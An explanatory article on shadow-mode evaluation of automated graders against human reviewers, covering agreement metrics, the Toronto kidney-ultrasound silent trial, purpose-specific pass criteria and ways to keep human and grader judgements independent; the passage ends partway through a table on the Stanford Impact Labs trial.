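# Shadow-mode evaluation of automated graders against human judgements

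## What running a grader in shadow mode means

An automated grader is a program that scores or labels cases people would otherwise judge, such as student essays, grant applications, medical scans or chatbot answers. Most new graders are language models that work from a rubric, a written description of what each score means. In a shadow run, the grader and human reviewers score the same live cases over the same period, but nobody sees or acts on the grader's scores until the run is over and someone compares the two sets of judgements. An organisation does this to find out how closely the grader matches its reviewers, and which cases it gets wrong, before anything depends on it.

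### One case from arrival to comparison

Suppose a foundation scores grant applications from 1 to 10 and sends every application that averages 7 or more to a funding panel. Two reviewers read an application as usual and give it an 8 and a 7. That evening the grader receives the same text and rubric, but not the reviewers' scores, and returns a 5. A program saves the 5 in a table that neither the reviewers nor the panel can open, along with the time, the grader's version and the exact text it received. The application goes to the panel because only the human scores count. Three months later an analyst compares the two records and finds that, if the foundation had used the grader's score instead, it would have turned away an application that the reviewers passed.

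The reviewers' average of 7.5 is the human reference for this application, meaning the human judgement, single or combined, against which the analyst compares the grader. The reference can be wrong, since reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other. The score of 7 needed to reach the panel is a decision threshold, the score at which a case gets different treatment.

With a threshold in place, the analyst can calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases people label positive that the grader also labels positive, and specificity is the share of cases people label negative that the grader also labels negative. Suppose reviewers score 40 of 200 applications at 7 or above. If the grader also scores 30 of those 40 at 7 or above, its sensitivity is 75%. If it scores 144 of the other 160 below 7, its specificity is 90%. If the foundation lowered the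 grader's threshold to 6, sensitivity would rise because more of the 40 would pass, but specificity would fall because more of the 160 would pass too.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across their whole range, regardless of the threshold. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. A grader can have a high correlation with the reviewers and still have a serious fault. If it gave every application exactly two points less than the reviewers did, its correlation with them would be 1, but it would turn away every application they had scored 7 or 8.

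### Stored tests, advice and filtering

Teams usually test a grader on stored cases first, and they should, because such a test takes little effort and catches gross faults. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) describes a careful test of graders meant to rate how faithful language models' texts were to their input. The researchers labelled 540 stored texts by hand with the graders' scores hidden, revised the grader's instructions until its labels came closer to their own, and checked the result on 108 more texts. Between the two samples, a grader built on the model DeepSeek fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches by chance, while one built on the model Kimi barely changed (0.712 to 0.711). The researchers had used DeepSeek while revising the instructions, and they suspected that the instructions had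 come to fit the 540 texts too closely, though with only 108 texts in the second sample, some of the fall may be due to chance.

That test had hidden scores and fresh cases, but it was not a shadow run because both samples were designed to balance the texts by model, language and factuality, and a live stream of cases has no such balance. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes the same point about hospitals, where stored training data may miss the real mix of patients, the variation in how staff acquire images, and the surrounding workflow.

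Showing the grader's scores to reviewers as advice differs from running it in shadow mode, because the human scores are then no longer independent of the grader's. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies of medical AI after development, describes a brain-scan study in which a language model's help improved diagnostic performance on average but also led to some wrongly changed decisions. A shadow run avoids this influence, but it cannot show how reviewers would use the scores if they had them.

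A grader that works in the background but decides which cases get more attention is not in shadow mode, though this is the arrangement people most easily mistake for it. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes an example at ETS, the American testing company. One person scored each essay, and ETS's automated grader, e-rater, scored it in the background. The human score stood if the two were close; otherwise the essay went to a second reader, which happened about 15% of the time. Only human scores counted. The scheme worked well in a study of 5,950 people who had taken the same writing test twice. With a single reader, the score from one occasion was within half a point of the result from the other for 72.9% of them. This rose to 75.5% with the e-rater check and 76.6% with two readers for every essay.

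This arrangement is useful, but it is a filter because the grader's score changes what happens to the essay. It also biases the record for anyone who later wants to evaluate the grader. A second reader checks only the essays on which the grader and the first reader disagree, so mistakes they share go undetected.

### Where the practice comes from

Software engineers needed a way to try new code on real traffic without exposing users to it. Facebook (2008) expected its chat feature to go from no users to 70 million almost overnight, so before the release it had ordinary Facebook pages connect to the chat servers and simulate sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. The company called this a "dark launch" and used it to test load and find bugs, not to check anyone's judgement. *Dark Launching* (2020), a short definition of the term, adds that the same method can run old and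 new code in parallel and compare their results, while returning only one answer to the user. It also warns that people now also use the term for partial releases, in which some users do get the new version.

The parallel form is the closer ancestor of a shadow run. *Scientist* (2015) announced GitHub's code library of the same name, which the company had used while rewriting the code that controls who can open each project. For each live request, the library runs the old and new code in random order, stores any difference between the results along with the context and running times, and returns the old code's answer. GitHub's engineers thought ordinary tests were not enough because real data contain errors that nobody thinks to test for. When they investigated mismatches, they usually found the fault in the new code, but sometimes in the old code or the data.

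Two of their lessons also apply to graders. First, a mismatch is a reason to look at the case, but it does not by itself show that the new version is wrong. Second, GitHub ran the library only on operations that read data, because a trial version that writes to the same database as the original can alter what is being tested. A grader that leaves a note or a flag in the case file creates the same problem.

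The practice of comparing human and machine scores on the same work is older still. Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, described a program that predicted teachers' ratings from 30 features a computer could count, such as commas, word length and the proportion of common words. Page derived the feature weights from one set of 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students, which four human experts had also rated. With the computer counted as a fifth rater, the correlations between pairs of raters all lay between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page considered the five indistinguishable in practice. This standard was easy to meet, since the human experts agreed with each other only moderately, but it set the pattern of judging a grader against the level of agreement between humans. ETS used the same standard for e-rater decades later. Monaghan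 and Bridgeman report a correlation of 0.81 between two human readers and 0.76 between a human reader and e-rater.

By then automated scoring was already in live use. *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005) reports that in 1999 the GMAT, an admission test for business schools, became the first large-scale assessment to adopt it. The paper describes automated scoring as a complement to expert raters, not a replacement for them.

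Hospitals adopted shadow mode because a wrong prediction can harm a patient. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at Duke University's health system, where a model must first do well on past patients. Staff then connect it to the live record system in "silent mode", where clinicians cannot see its output. At the end of the period, they compare its risk scores with what happened to each patient. A few clinical leaders look at delayed results to check whether the proposed thresholds make sense. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists four names for the practice: silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation.

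### The infant-kidney trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why live data matter. It tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The patients were mostly infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by urine not draining properly. In many children it goes away by itself, but others need an operation, and finding out which usually takes years of repeat scans and sometimes an invasive test with a radioactive tracer. The model was meant to identify from an early ultrasound which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

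The team trained it on 1,643 kidney images from 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of that collection. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The clinicians wanted a threshold that would catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing an obstruction does the most harm. At that threshold the model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on the stored images.

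From August to December 2020, the clinicians treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the same day's ultrasounds without sharing the predictions. On 523 new kidney images from 150 patients, the AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% only because the model labelled every kidney as obstructed, so specificity was 0%.

The team first suspected differences between the patients. The new children were younger, 35 weeks old on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then looked at the image files and found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same cropping and adjustment steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and reading them in again raised the AUROC to 0.84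 for the image-only model and 0.85 for the one that also used age and side, with no retraining.

Those two figures come from the same images used to guide the repair, so they could overstate how well it worked. The team therefore retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial on 711 further images from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.92 for the images-only model and 0.91 for the other. This design cannot separate the effect of retraining on the last improvement from the effect of using a different set of patients.

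| | Stored test | First silent trial | First silent trial, format repaired | Second silent trial, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 69% | 0% | 26% | 52% |

*Results for the images-only model of Kwong and colleagues.*

The bottom row gets less attention than the top one but matters more for a decision. After the repair, the model ranked kidneys about as well as it ever had, so the AUROC alone would not have shown that the threshold no longer worked as the clinicians had intended. At that threshold, the model caught nearly every obstruction, well above the 90% target, but it also flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not go on to surgery.

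No test on the original collection could have revealed the fault, because the test images, a random fifth of the collection, were JPEG files like the rest. A batch of recent images from the hospital's archive might also have exposed it, provided they came by the same route as the live ones. The test had to give the model its input exactly as it would receive it in use. A language-model grader faces the same risk when, for instance, its developers tested it on clean text but the live system sends it scanned documents or cuts off long ones.

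The human reference in Toronto was whether the child had an operation. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the family's wishes, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines of the day, as well as on the kidney. The predictions were hidden from surgeons because seeing them could have influenced the decisions used to test the model.

A collapse this complete is unusual, but partial ones are common. El Arab and colleagues found that models with strong results on stored or internal data often did worse in live or external testing. They also cite an exception, a model monitored live with its output withheld from clinicians, whose performance stayed stable even as conditions changed.

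### A practice without agreed rules

The name "silent trial" reveals little about what the researchers did, so readers have to check each report. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for such trials from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and kept 75. The 75 differed widely in what they called the practice, how they described it and why they had done it. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's output against what local clinicians found to be true of the patient, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. This gap is especially serious for a grader, because a shadow run measures very little without a sound human reference.

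The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is trying to write them. McCradden, who leads the project and was one of the researchers on the kidney trial, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the group would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. McCradden and colleagues want the guidance to cover the choice of thresholds, fairness to local groups of patients and the fit with daily work, as well as accuracy.

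### What it costs

The grader's scores are cheap, so the expense of a shadow run comes from human review. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale up. How much a shadow run adds depends on what the reviewers were already doing. If the foundation's two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on an application, 600 applications take 400 hours, but the foundation would have paid for those hours anyway. If it normally uses one reviewer and adds a second to get a steadier reference, the run adds 200 hours. If nobody reviewed the cases before, all the review hours are extra. Monaghan and Bridgeman report that ETS, which ran a large test, found that one reader and one essay did not give reliable scores. It needed at least two of each, and had to recruit, train and pay readers who were scarce and busy.

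Shadow mode also delays deployment. The first kidney trial took five months to collect its 523 images, and the team needed a second trial after the repair. Runs take longer when cases are rare or outcomes take months to appear, and medical trials may also need an ethics board's approval before they start. Duke uses some of this time to finish the screens and procedures that clinicians will need later. GitHub advised running a comparison only long enough to gain confidence, since running everything twice slows the system down. During the run, the organisation still pays for full human review, and when the grader is right about a case that the reviewers got wrong, nobody finds out in time to help.

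## Deciding what the grader would be used for and what would count as good enough

Whether the paired scores from a shadow run are good enough depends on what the organisation wants the grader to do, because a grader can suit one purpose and be useless for another. *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020) lists the specific purpose of the scoring among the things a testing company must consider before it deploys a grader. Most organisations have one of five purposes: replacing a reviewer, acting as a second reader, filtering cases, picking the best of several candidates, or estimating an overall rate.

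### Replacing a reviewer

If the grader's score replaces a person's, each score has to fall on the right side of the decision threshold. A one-point error can reverse the outcome for a case near the threshold, but not for one far from it.

Texas's school reading and writing exams produced about 9.7 million written answers in spring 2024. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that a scoring engine alone graded about 72% of them. People graded the rest, and the human score counted for those answers. The agency had first tried the engine on the spring 2023 exams, which people had scored in full. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, the agency ran the engine on those answers after the results had gone out and compared the two sets of scores, including for five groups of pupils.

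Later appeals showed that a point or two can decide whether a pupil passes. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* describes one high school where the district sent back 59 tests. Twenty-two returned with higher scores, and seven of those pupils moved from failing to passing. These figures don't give the engine's error rate, because the district chose which tests to send and a second human reader might have changed some scores anyway. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a pupil's raw score is within one point of the next performance level.

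An analyst considering replacement should therefore substitute the grader's scores for the reviewers' and count the decisions that change. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) summarises a widely used 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer that includes this simulated swap as well as the usual agreement statistics.

### Acting as a second reader

If the grader is used only to check a first reader's score, it affects the result when the gap between their scores triggers another reading. Its score therefore needs to differ from the first reader's on the cases the first reader got wrong. A grader that is consistently too harsh triggers needless extra readings, but people still decide the final score.

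ETS researchers tested this on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), they deliberately biased the grader, as if they had built it on essays from a less able group. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the final writing score went up, presumably because more essays got another reading.

The harmful errors are those the grader shares with the first reader. If a long, fluent essay with no argument impresses both, for example, their scores will be close and nobody will look at it again. To find such errors, the organisation needs another human opinion on some of the cases where the two agree. If it averages the two scores instead of using the gap between them to trigger a review, the grader's bias directly affects the result, and the grader has to meet much the same standard as one that replaces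 a human reader.

### Filtering cases

A grader used as a filter decides which cases people see, so its sensitivity matters most. Reviewers notice false alarms, which waste their time, but they never notice misses because nobody opens those cases.

The Texas exams also use a filter with simple rules that give a zero, without human review, to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that mostly copy the exam's own text. These two rules caught 15% of third-grade essays. Most of those zeros are probably right, but the agency's random human checks did not cover them. Its agreement figures also exclude every answer that the engine or a person had marked as unscorable, so high agreement on the remaining essays is not evidence that the filter works. A shadow run can supply that evidence if people review the essays the filter would have given a zero.

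### Picking the best of several candidates

To pick a winner, the grader has to put competing candidates in the right order. Its correlation with the reference over all cases can be a poor guide to how well it does this. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers from Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores.

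The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. Landesberg then worked out what would happen if the grader chose the best of the four answers to each prompt, using a measure called recovery:

recovery = (grader's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is the average reference score of the answers picked that way, so 0% means the grader picks no better than chance and 100% means it always picks the best answer. The grader's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random picks.

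The overall correlation was misleading because it combines the grader's ability to tell prompts apart with its ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. A grader that detects this will have a higher correlation, but that doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. Here, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the grader's. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. A foundation that funds one project in each region could have the same problem. Its grader might correlate well with the reviewers by giving higher scores to regions with stronger applications, but choose almost at random within each region.

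Ties made the problem worse, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the chosen answer's reference score will average 0.74, however well the grader does on other prompts.

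The choice of test cases can also make a grader look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, though the grader was no better at separating the original four answers. A team should test on candidates that are as close to each other in quality as the ones the grader will be used on.

On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% to 69% across five models used as graders, with GPT-5.2 the highest. When there were only two candidates, asking the grader which answer was better, instead of scoring each one separately, raised recovery from 21% to 61%. With four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring in two small tests. The shadow run should therefore use the same format as the planned selection.

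The reference scores in the main test may not have come from people. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, with reference scores from GPT-5. If it is the same benchmark, the 21% compares two sets of scores from one model, and a comparison with human reviewers could give quite a different result. The general problem does not depend on this, since Landesberg also found it on 512 mathematics prompts whose answers were either right or wrong. The gap was smaller there, with an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%.

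### Estimating an overall rate

Someone who wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are harmful, or which of two chatbots is better on average, can tolerate many errors on single cases because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement is often the right measure for comparing whole models. But errors that consistently lean in one direction bias the average, and grading more cases does not remove that bias. It only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% confidence intervals from a grader's raw scores. Such intervals should contain the true average 95 times in 100, but these missed it in all 50 repetitions.

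A grader's average error can also change with the material it grades. Landesberg and Narayan corrected their grader using ordinary answers, and the correction also worked for three other versions of the chatbot. For a version built to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that wants to track a rate over time or across products needs to check the average error in each setting.

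### Weighing misses against false alarms

Before setting a pass mark for a filter or a replacement, the team has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 reports of bad chatbot answers come in, and a senior panel later finds that 20 were severe. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses 2 severe reports and raises 49 false alarms (5% of the other 980). The usual human reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and so misses 4 severe reports and raises about 10 false alarms.

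| | Misses | False alarms | Loss if a miss costs 50 false alarms | Loss if a miss costs 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 2 | 49 | 149 | 69 |
| Human reviewer | 4 | 9.8 | about 210 | about 50 |

*Losses for 1,000 reports, counted in false alarms.*

The grader avoids two misses but raises 39.2 extra false alarms, so it breaks even when a miss is as harmful as 19.6 false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, and the worse one if the ratio is 10. The team therefore only has to agree whether a miss is worse than about 20 false alarms, without putting an exact figure on the harm. It should agree on this before the results arrive, because anyone who picks the ratio afterwards can get either verdict.

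The break-even point also depends on how common severe cases are. With 50 severe reports in 1,000 it would fall to 7.6, and with 5 it would rise to about 80. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this trade-off, because it is 98.6% for the human and 94.9% for the grader however serious a miss is. Using the grader's flags to estimate the rate of severe cases would also give too high a figure, since it flags 67 reports, or 6.7%, when only 2% are severe.

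Medical researchers call a similar calculation "net benefit". It counts the true cases a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how much they matter. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) includes net benefit in the core evidence from a silent deployment, along with sensitivity, specificity and the number of alerts staff should expect. In the example, someone would have to deal with 67 flagged reports instead of about 26. The calculation leaves out the cost of the first reading, and including it would usually favour the grader.

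### What to put in writing before the run

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) shows how to commit to a standard in advance. The system it describes questioned 247 students about their own programs and graded the answers. Before extracting any examination data for analysis, the researchers fixed five criteria, each with a numeric threshold. They report the outcome of each one and treat a failed criterion as a finding instead of revising it. The criteria also have to match the intended use. None of the five compared the system's grades with those of human examiners, as the researchers acknowledge, so meeting them all would still not have shown that the system could replace an examiner.

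Without a pass mark for each criterion, a team can report whichever statistic looks best. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test question on which the grader had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average score as the human raters. Both results would normally count as a pass. But the grader reached only 0.25 out of 1 on a measure of how well it predicted the true score, which is the average a response would get from very many qualified reviewers. The plan should specify whether the grader must pass every criterion and, if not, which one decides.

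The plan also needs a margin, meaning how far the grader's agreement with human reviewers may fall below the reviewers' agreement with each other. Without a number, people can call almost any result "close to human". But a margin alone can let through a weak grader when the reviewers agree poorly. If their kappa is only 0.45, a margin of 0.10 allows a grader at 0.35. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework therefore also requires a minimum level of agreement, regardless of how well the humans agree.

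An end date stops the team from waiting for a lucky result. Suppose a grader is below standard but has a 10% chance of passing in any one month. If the team judges each month separately and stops at the first pass, the grader has a 47% chance of passing within six months. When the important cases are rare, the plan can end the evaluation after a set number of them instead of on a set date.

The plan should also name the person who makes the decision. Rotou and Rupp argue that evaluating a grader takes professional judgement and an understanding of risk as well as statistics. If the people who built the grader make that judgement alone, they can easily dismiss a criterion it failed as minor.

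Finally, the team should set aside some cases that it never uses to adjust the grader's prompt. Otherwise the prompt can come to fit the quirks of the test cases, as may have happened to the DeepSeek grader that did worse on fresh texts. The Texas Education Agency report shows how hard it is to keep such cases separate. The agency's contractor used 70% of a sample to build each scoring model, 15% to combine the models and 15% to test the result. But it also used the test portion to build the part of the engine that decides which answers are too uncertain to score without a person. The report's summary says that every question met the criteria on the full random sample but, judging by the report's description of the method, that sample includes answers the engine was trained on. The separate results for the held-out 15% are better evidence of how the engine would score new answers.

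The grader must also stay fixed during the final test. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends silent evaluation of a "locked" model. For a language-model grader, that means fixing the model version, the prompt and the rubric. If the team changes any of these after seeing the held-out results, it needs new cases, which is why Kwong and colleagues ran a second silent trial after retraining their kidney model.

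For the foundation, the whole plan could fit on half a page:

- The grader must pass at least 90% of the applications that reviewers score 7 or higher, and no more than 15% of the others.
- Its agreement with a reviewer may fall at most 0.05 below the agreement between two reviewers, and never below 0.60.
- The run ends after 600 applications. The analyst may use 400 of them to improve the prompt and sees the grader's results on the other 200, chosen at random, only once.
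- The head of grants, who had no part in building the grader, decides within a month.

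## Keeping the human and automated judgements independent

A pass mark for agreement is meaningful only if the reviewers and the grader score separately. People tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If reviewers can see the grader's score, their agreement with it partly reflects anchoring.

In the foundation's example, suppose the reviewers who gave 8 and 7 had seen the grader's 5 and each moved halfway towards it. They would have given 6.5 and 6, halving the gap between their average and the grader's score, and the application would not have gone to the panel. The effect on correlation can be even larger. If the reviewers' private scores had the same spread as the grader's but no correlation with them, reviewers who moved halfway every time would produce a correlation of 0.71.

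### How far reviewers move

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people chose themes for each excerpt from a list of 20, and the researchers kept any theme that at least three of them chose. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a list of suggestions, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.

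The unaided group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, while the groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. The researchers used the human labels to evaluate GPT-4 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of the model's positive labels that people also gave. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions, though its labels were the same both times. A repeat with Meta's Llama model gave a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79.

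Seeing the same suggestions also made people agree more with each other. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. An analyst who compares the grader's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other would therefore find both inflated, with no sign of a problem. Estimated rates changed too, with one rare theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, going from 4 excerpts to 19.

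Automated figures can sway experts too, although experts with a clear rubric might move less than these crowdworkers, who were doing a task on which unaided people often disagree. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to grade the same course paper, which came with a made-up report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers who were given a figure of 87% marked the paper lower than those given 7%. A teacher who believed the report might reasonably take marks off for originality, but marks for logical structure also fell, even though the text was identical. So hiding the grader's score may not be enough if reviewers can see some other automated figure about the case.

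Averages can hide this influence. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten licensed therapists who audited notes from patients' first mental health appointments, before and after their screens began to show a language model's verdicts. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual auditors' pass rates changed by anywhere from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The large shifts were on items where auditors agreed with the model at least 90% of the time. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and without an independent reference nobody can tell whether the auditors got better or worse.

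The influence can also be lopsided. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants easily corrected the AI when it wrongly marked a rubric item as missing from a student's work, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as present. Human review of displayed scores may therefore catch a grader's harsh mistakes but miss its lenient ones.

### Keeping the grader's scores from reviewers

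The most obvious way for the automated grader's scores to reach reviewers is through a shared dashboard. The table of scores has to stay closed to managers as well as reviewers, and a log should record everyone who opens it. Summary figures need the same protection, because a reviewer who hears that the grader's average is 5.2 may start to score lower.

Some systems show the automated result only after the person has finished. In the field experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback after they had completed the grading. This order keeps the automated result from influencing the person's score for that case. But reviewers who see the output after each case will learn the automated grader's tendencies and may apply them to the next, so a shadow run hides every automated score until the end.

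The order of the queue can reveal the grader's scores even when the dashboard hides them. If the system puts low-scoring cases first or sends them to senior staff, reviewers soon learn to infer the score from a case's position or from who receives it. Cases should reach people in order of arrival or at random. Selecting cases by the grader's score also gives reviewers information about it. At Agents4Science, a conference that used AI authors and reviewers, three language models reviewed the papers, and those with an average score of 4.0 or more went on to human experts. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the experts reviewed these 79 papers without access to the AI reviews. But any expert who knew the procedure also knew that every paper had averaged at least 4.0. Filtering also meant that no expert checked the papers the models had rejected.

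Staff who both tune the grader and review cases know what it scores highly, and their own judgements may drift towards that. They may also write their preferences into the grader's prompt, so that it agrees with them more than with their colleagues. Different people should do the two jobs. If the team is too small for that, the analyst can leave the tuners' reviews out of the main comparison and report them separately.

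Cases used to tune a grader also need to be kept out of the comparison with human marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave a grader five human-marked essays as examples and excluded those five from the comparison. The grader's average mark rose from 53.6 with the marking scheme alone to 64.0 on the remaining essays, close to the human average of 66.3. The paper still warns that the grader might have learned which marks are usual without learning to tell good essays from bad ones.

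When the cases are chatbot answers, the chatbot's name can also sway reviewers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a language model and a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Before using the model, those who had read the flattering description rated it as more intelligent than those who had read the unflattering one (5.46 out of 7, against 4.79). The gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks with the model. The remedy is to hide the chatbot's name from both the reviewers and the grader.

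The blinding is worth checking. For studies in which people rate medical answers from language models, *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the raters whether they could tell which answers came from AI. At the end of a shadow run, the analyst could ask reviewers to guess the grader's score on a sample of cases. If the guesses match the grader's scores much better than the reviewers' own scores do, information about the grader's scores has probably leaked to the reviewers.

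### Keeping human verdicts from the grader

A program that fetches a live case file after the review will also pass the grader any comments, status flags and earlier scores added to the file. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this kind of information affects grading. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a score below 4. The earlier score was chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note, and the largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The note contained other details, so the earlier score alone may not explain the whole drop.

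The researchers also used real messages that a company's compliance system had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it was given no earlier label and 11.3% when it was given the wrong one. Telling the model to ignore earlier labels helped in a related test on messages that the system had labelled correctly, but a similar warning did not help on the one scoring task where they tried it. It is safer to give the grader a copy of the case from before anyone reviewed it, and to list exactly which fields it may receive.

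In that experiment the earlier verdicts were random or wrong. In a shadow run, the leaked verdict would be the human reference itself, so the grader would look better than it is. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave language models the rounded human score for each of 98 pieces of health research. The models' scoring became more accurate, although the models did not simply copy the number. An analyst therefore cannot rule out this leak by checking for identical scores.

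Past human verdicts may also be in the model's training data. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared models' ratings with a conference's decisions to accept or reject papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings matched the decisions best, but its training data ran well past the submission deadline, and the paper cautions that the data might have included the outcomes.

The remedy is to score cases before their human verdicts become public. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate social science research and publishes the results, suits this well. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan to run GPT-5 Pro on 59 papers whose evaluations were already public, and then on papers still under evaluation. A model cannot have learned a verdict that was unpublished when it scored the paper. If the model can search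 the web, the team also needs to turn search off or keep a record showing that it scored the paper before the evaluation was published.

A shadow run automatically has this protection if the grader scores cases as they arrive. A team that runs a newer model over the whole batch a year later may lose it if the decisions are public by then.

### The Stanford Impact Labs trial

A funder's trial shows that one project can include both shadow evidence and assisted review. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes testing AI on the first round of the organisation's grant process. The organisation receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers, including academics, practitioners and staff, score them against a shared rubric and shortlist about 15, which go to subject experts.

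The team built several AI agents that wrote literature reviews and other analyses of each proposal. A final agent then compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times and explained each choice. An Elo algorithm, which is used to rank chess players, turned the results into a ranking. Evaluating the whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

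The team first ran a backtest on more than 200 applications from four years of past funding rounds, comparing both the generalists' and the AI's rankings with the final funding decisions. The AI's rankings matched those decisions as well as the generalists' did, though the AI would have shortlisted somewhat different projects.

This test used stored proposals and took funding as the reference, which could favour either the generalists or the AI. The generalists had chosen which proposals went forward, so a proposal they rejected had little chance of funding, and the AI would get no credit for spotting its merits. But news of past awards may have been in the model's training data or in the material its agents gathered, which would have helped the AI.

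The team then ran the AI alongside its 2025–26 funding cycle. Reviewers worked as usual, but key decision makers received the AI reports before settling the final shortlist. The reports influenced decisions on borderline proposals and later helped staff choose subject experts and prepare interview questions.

| Part of the trial | Had the people deciding seen the AI's output? | Kind of evidence |
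|---|---|---|
| Backtest on past applications | No | Stored test |
| First-round reviews, 2025–26 | No | Shadow evidence |
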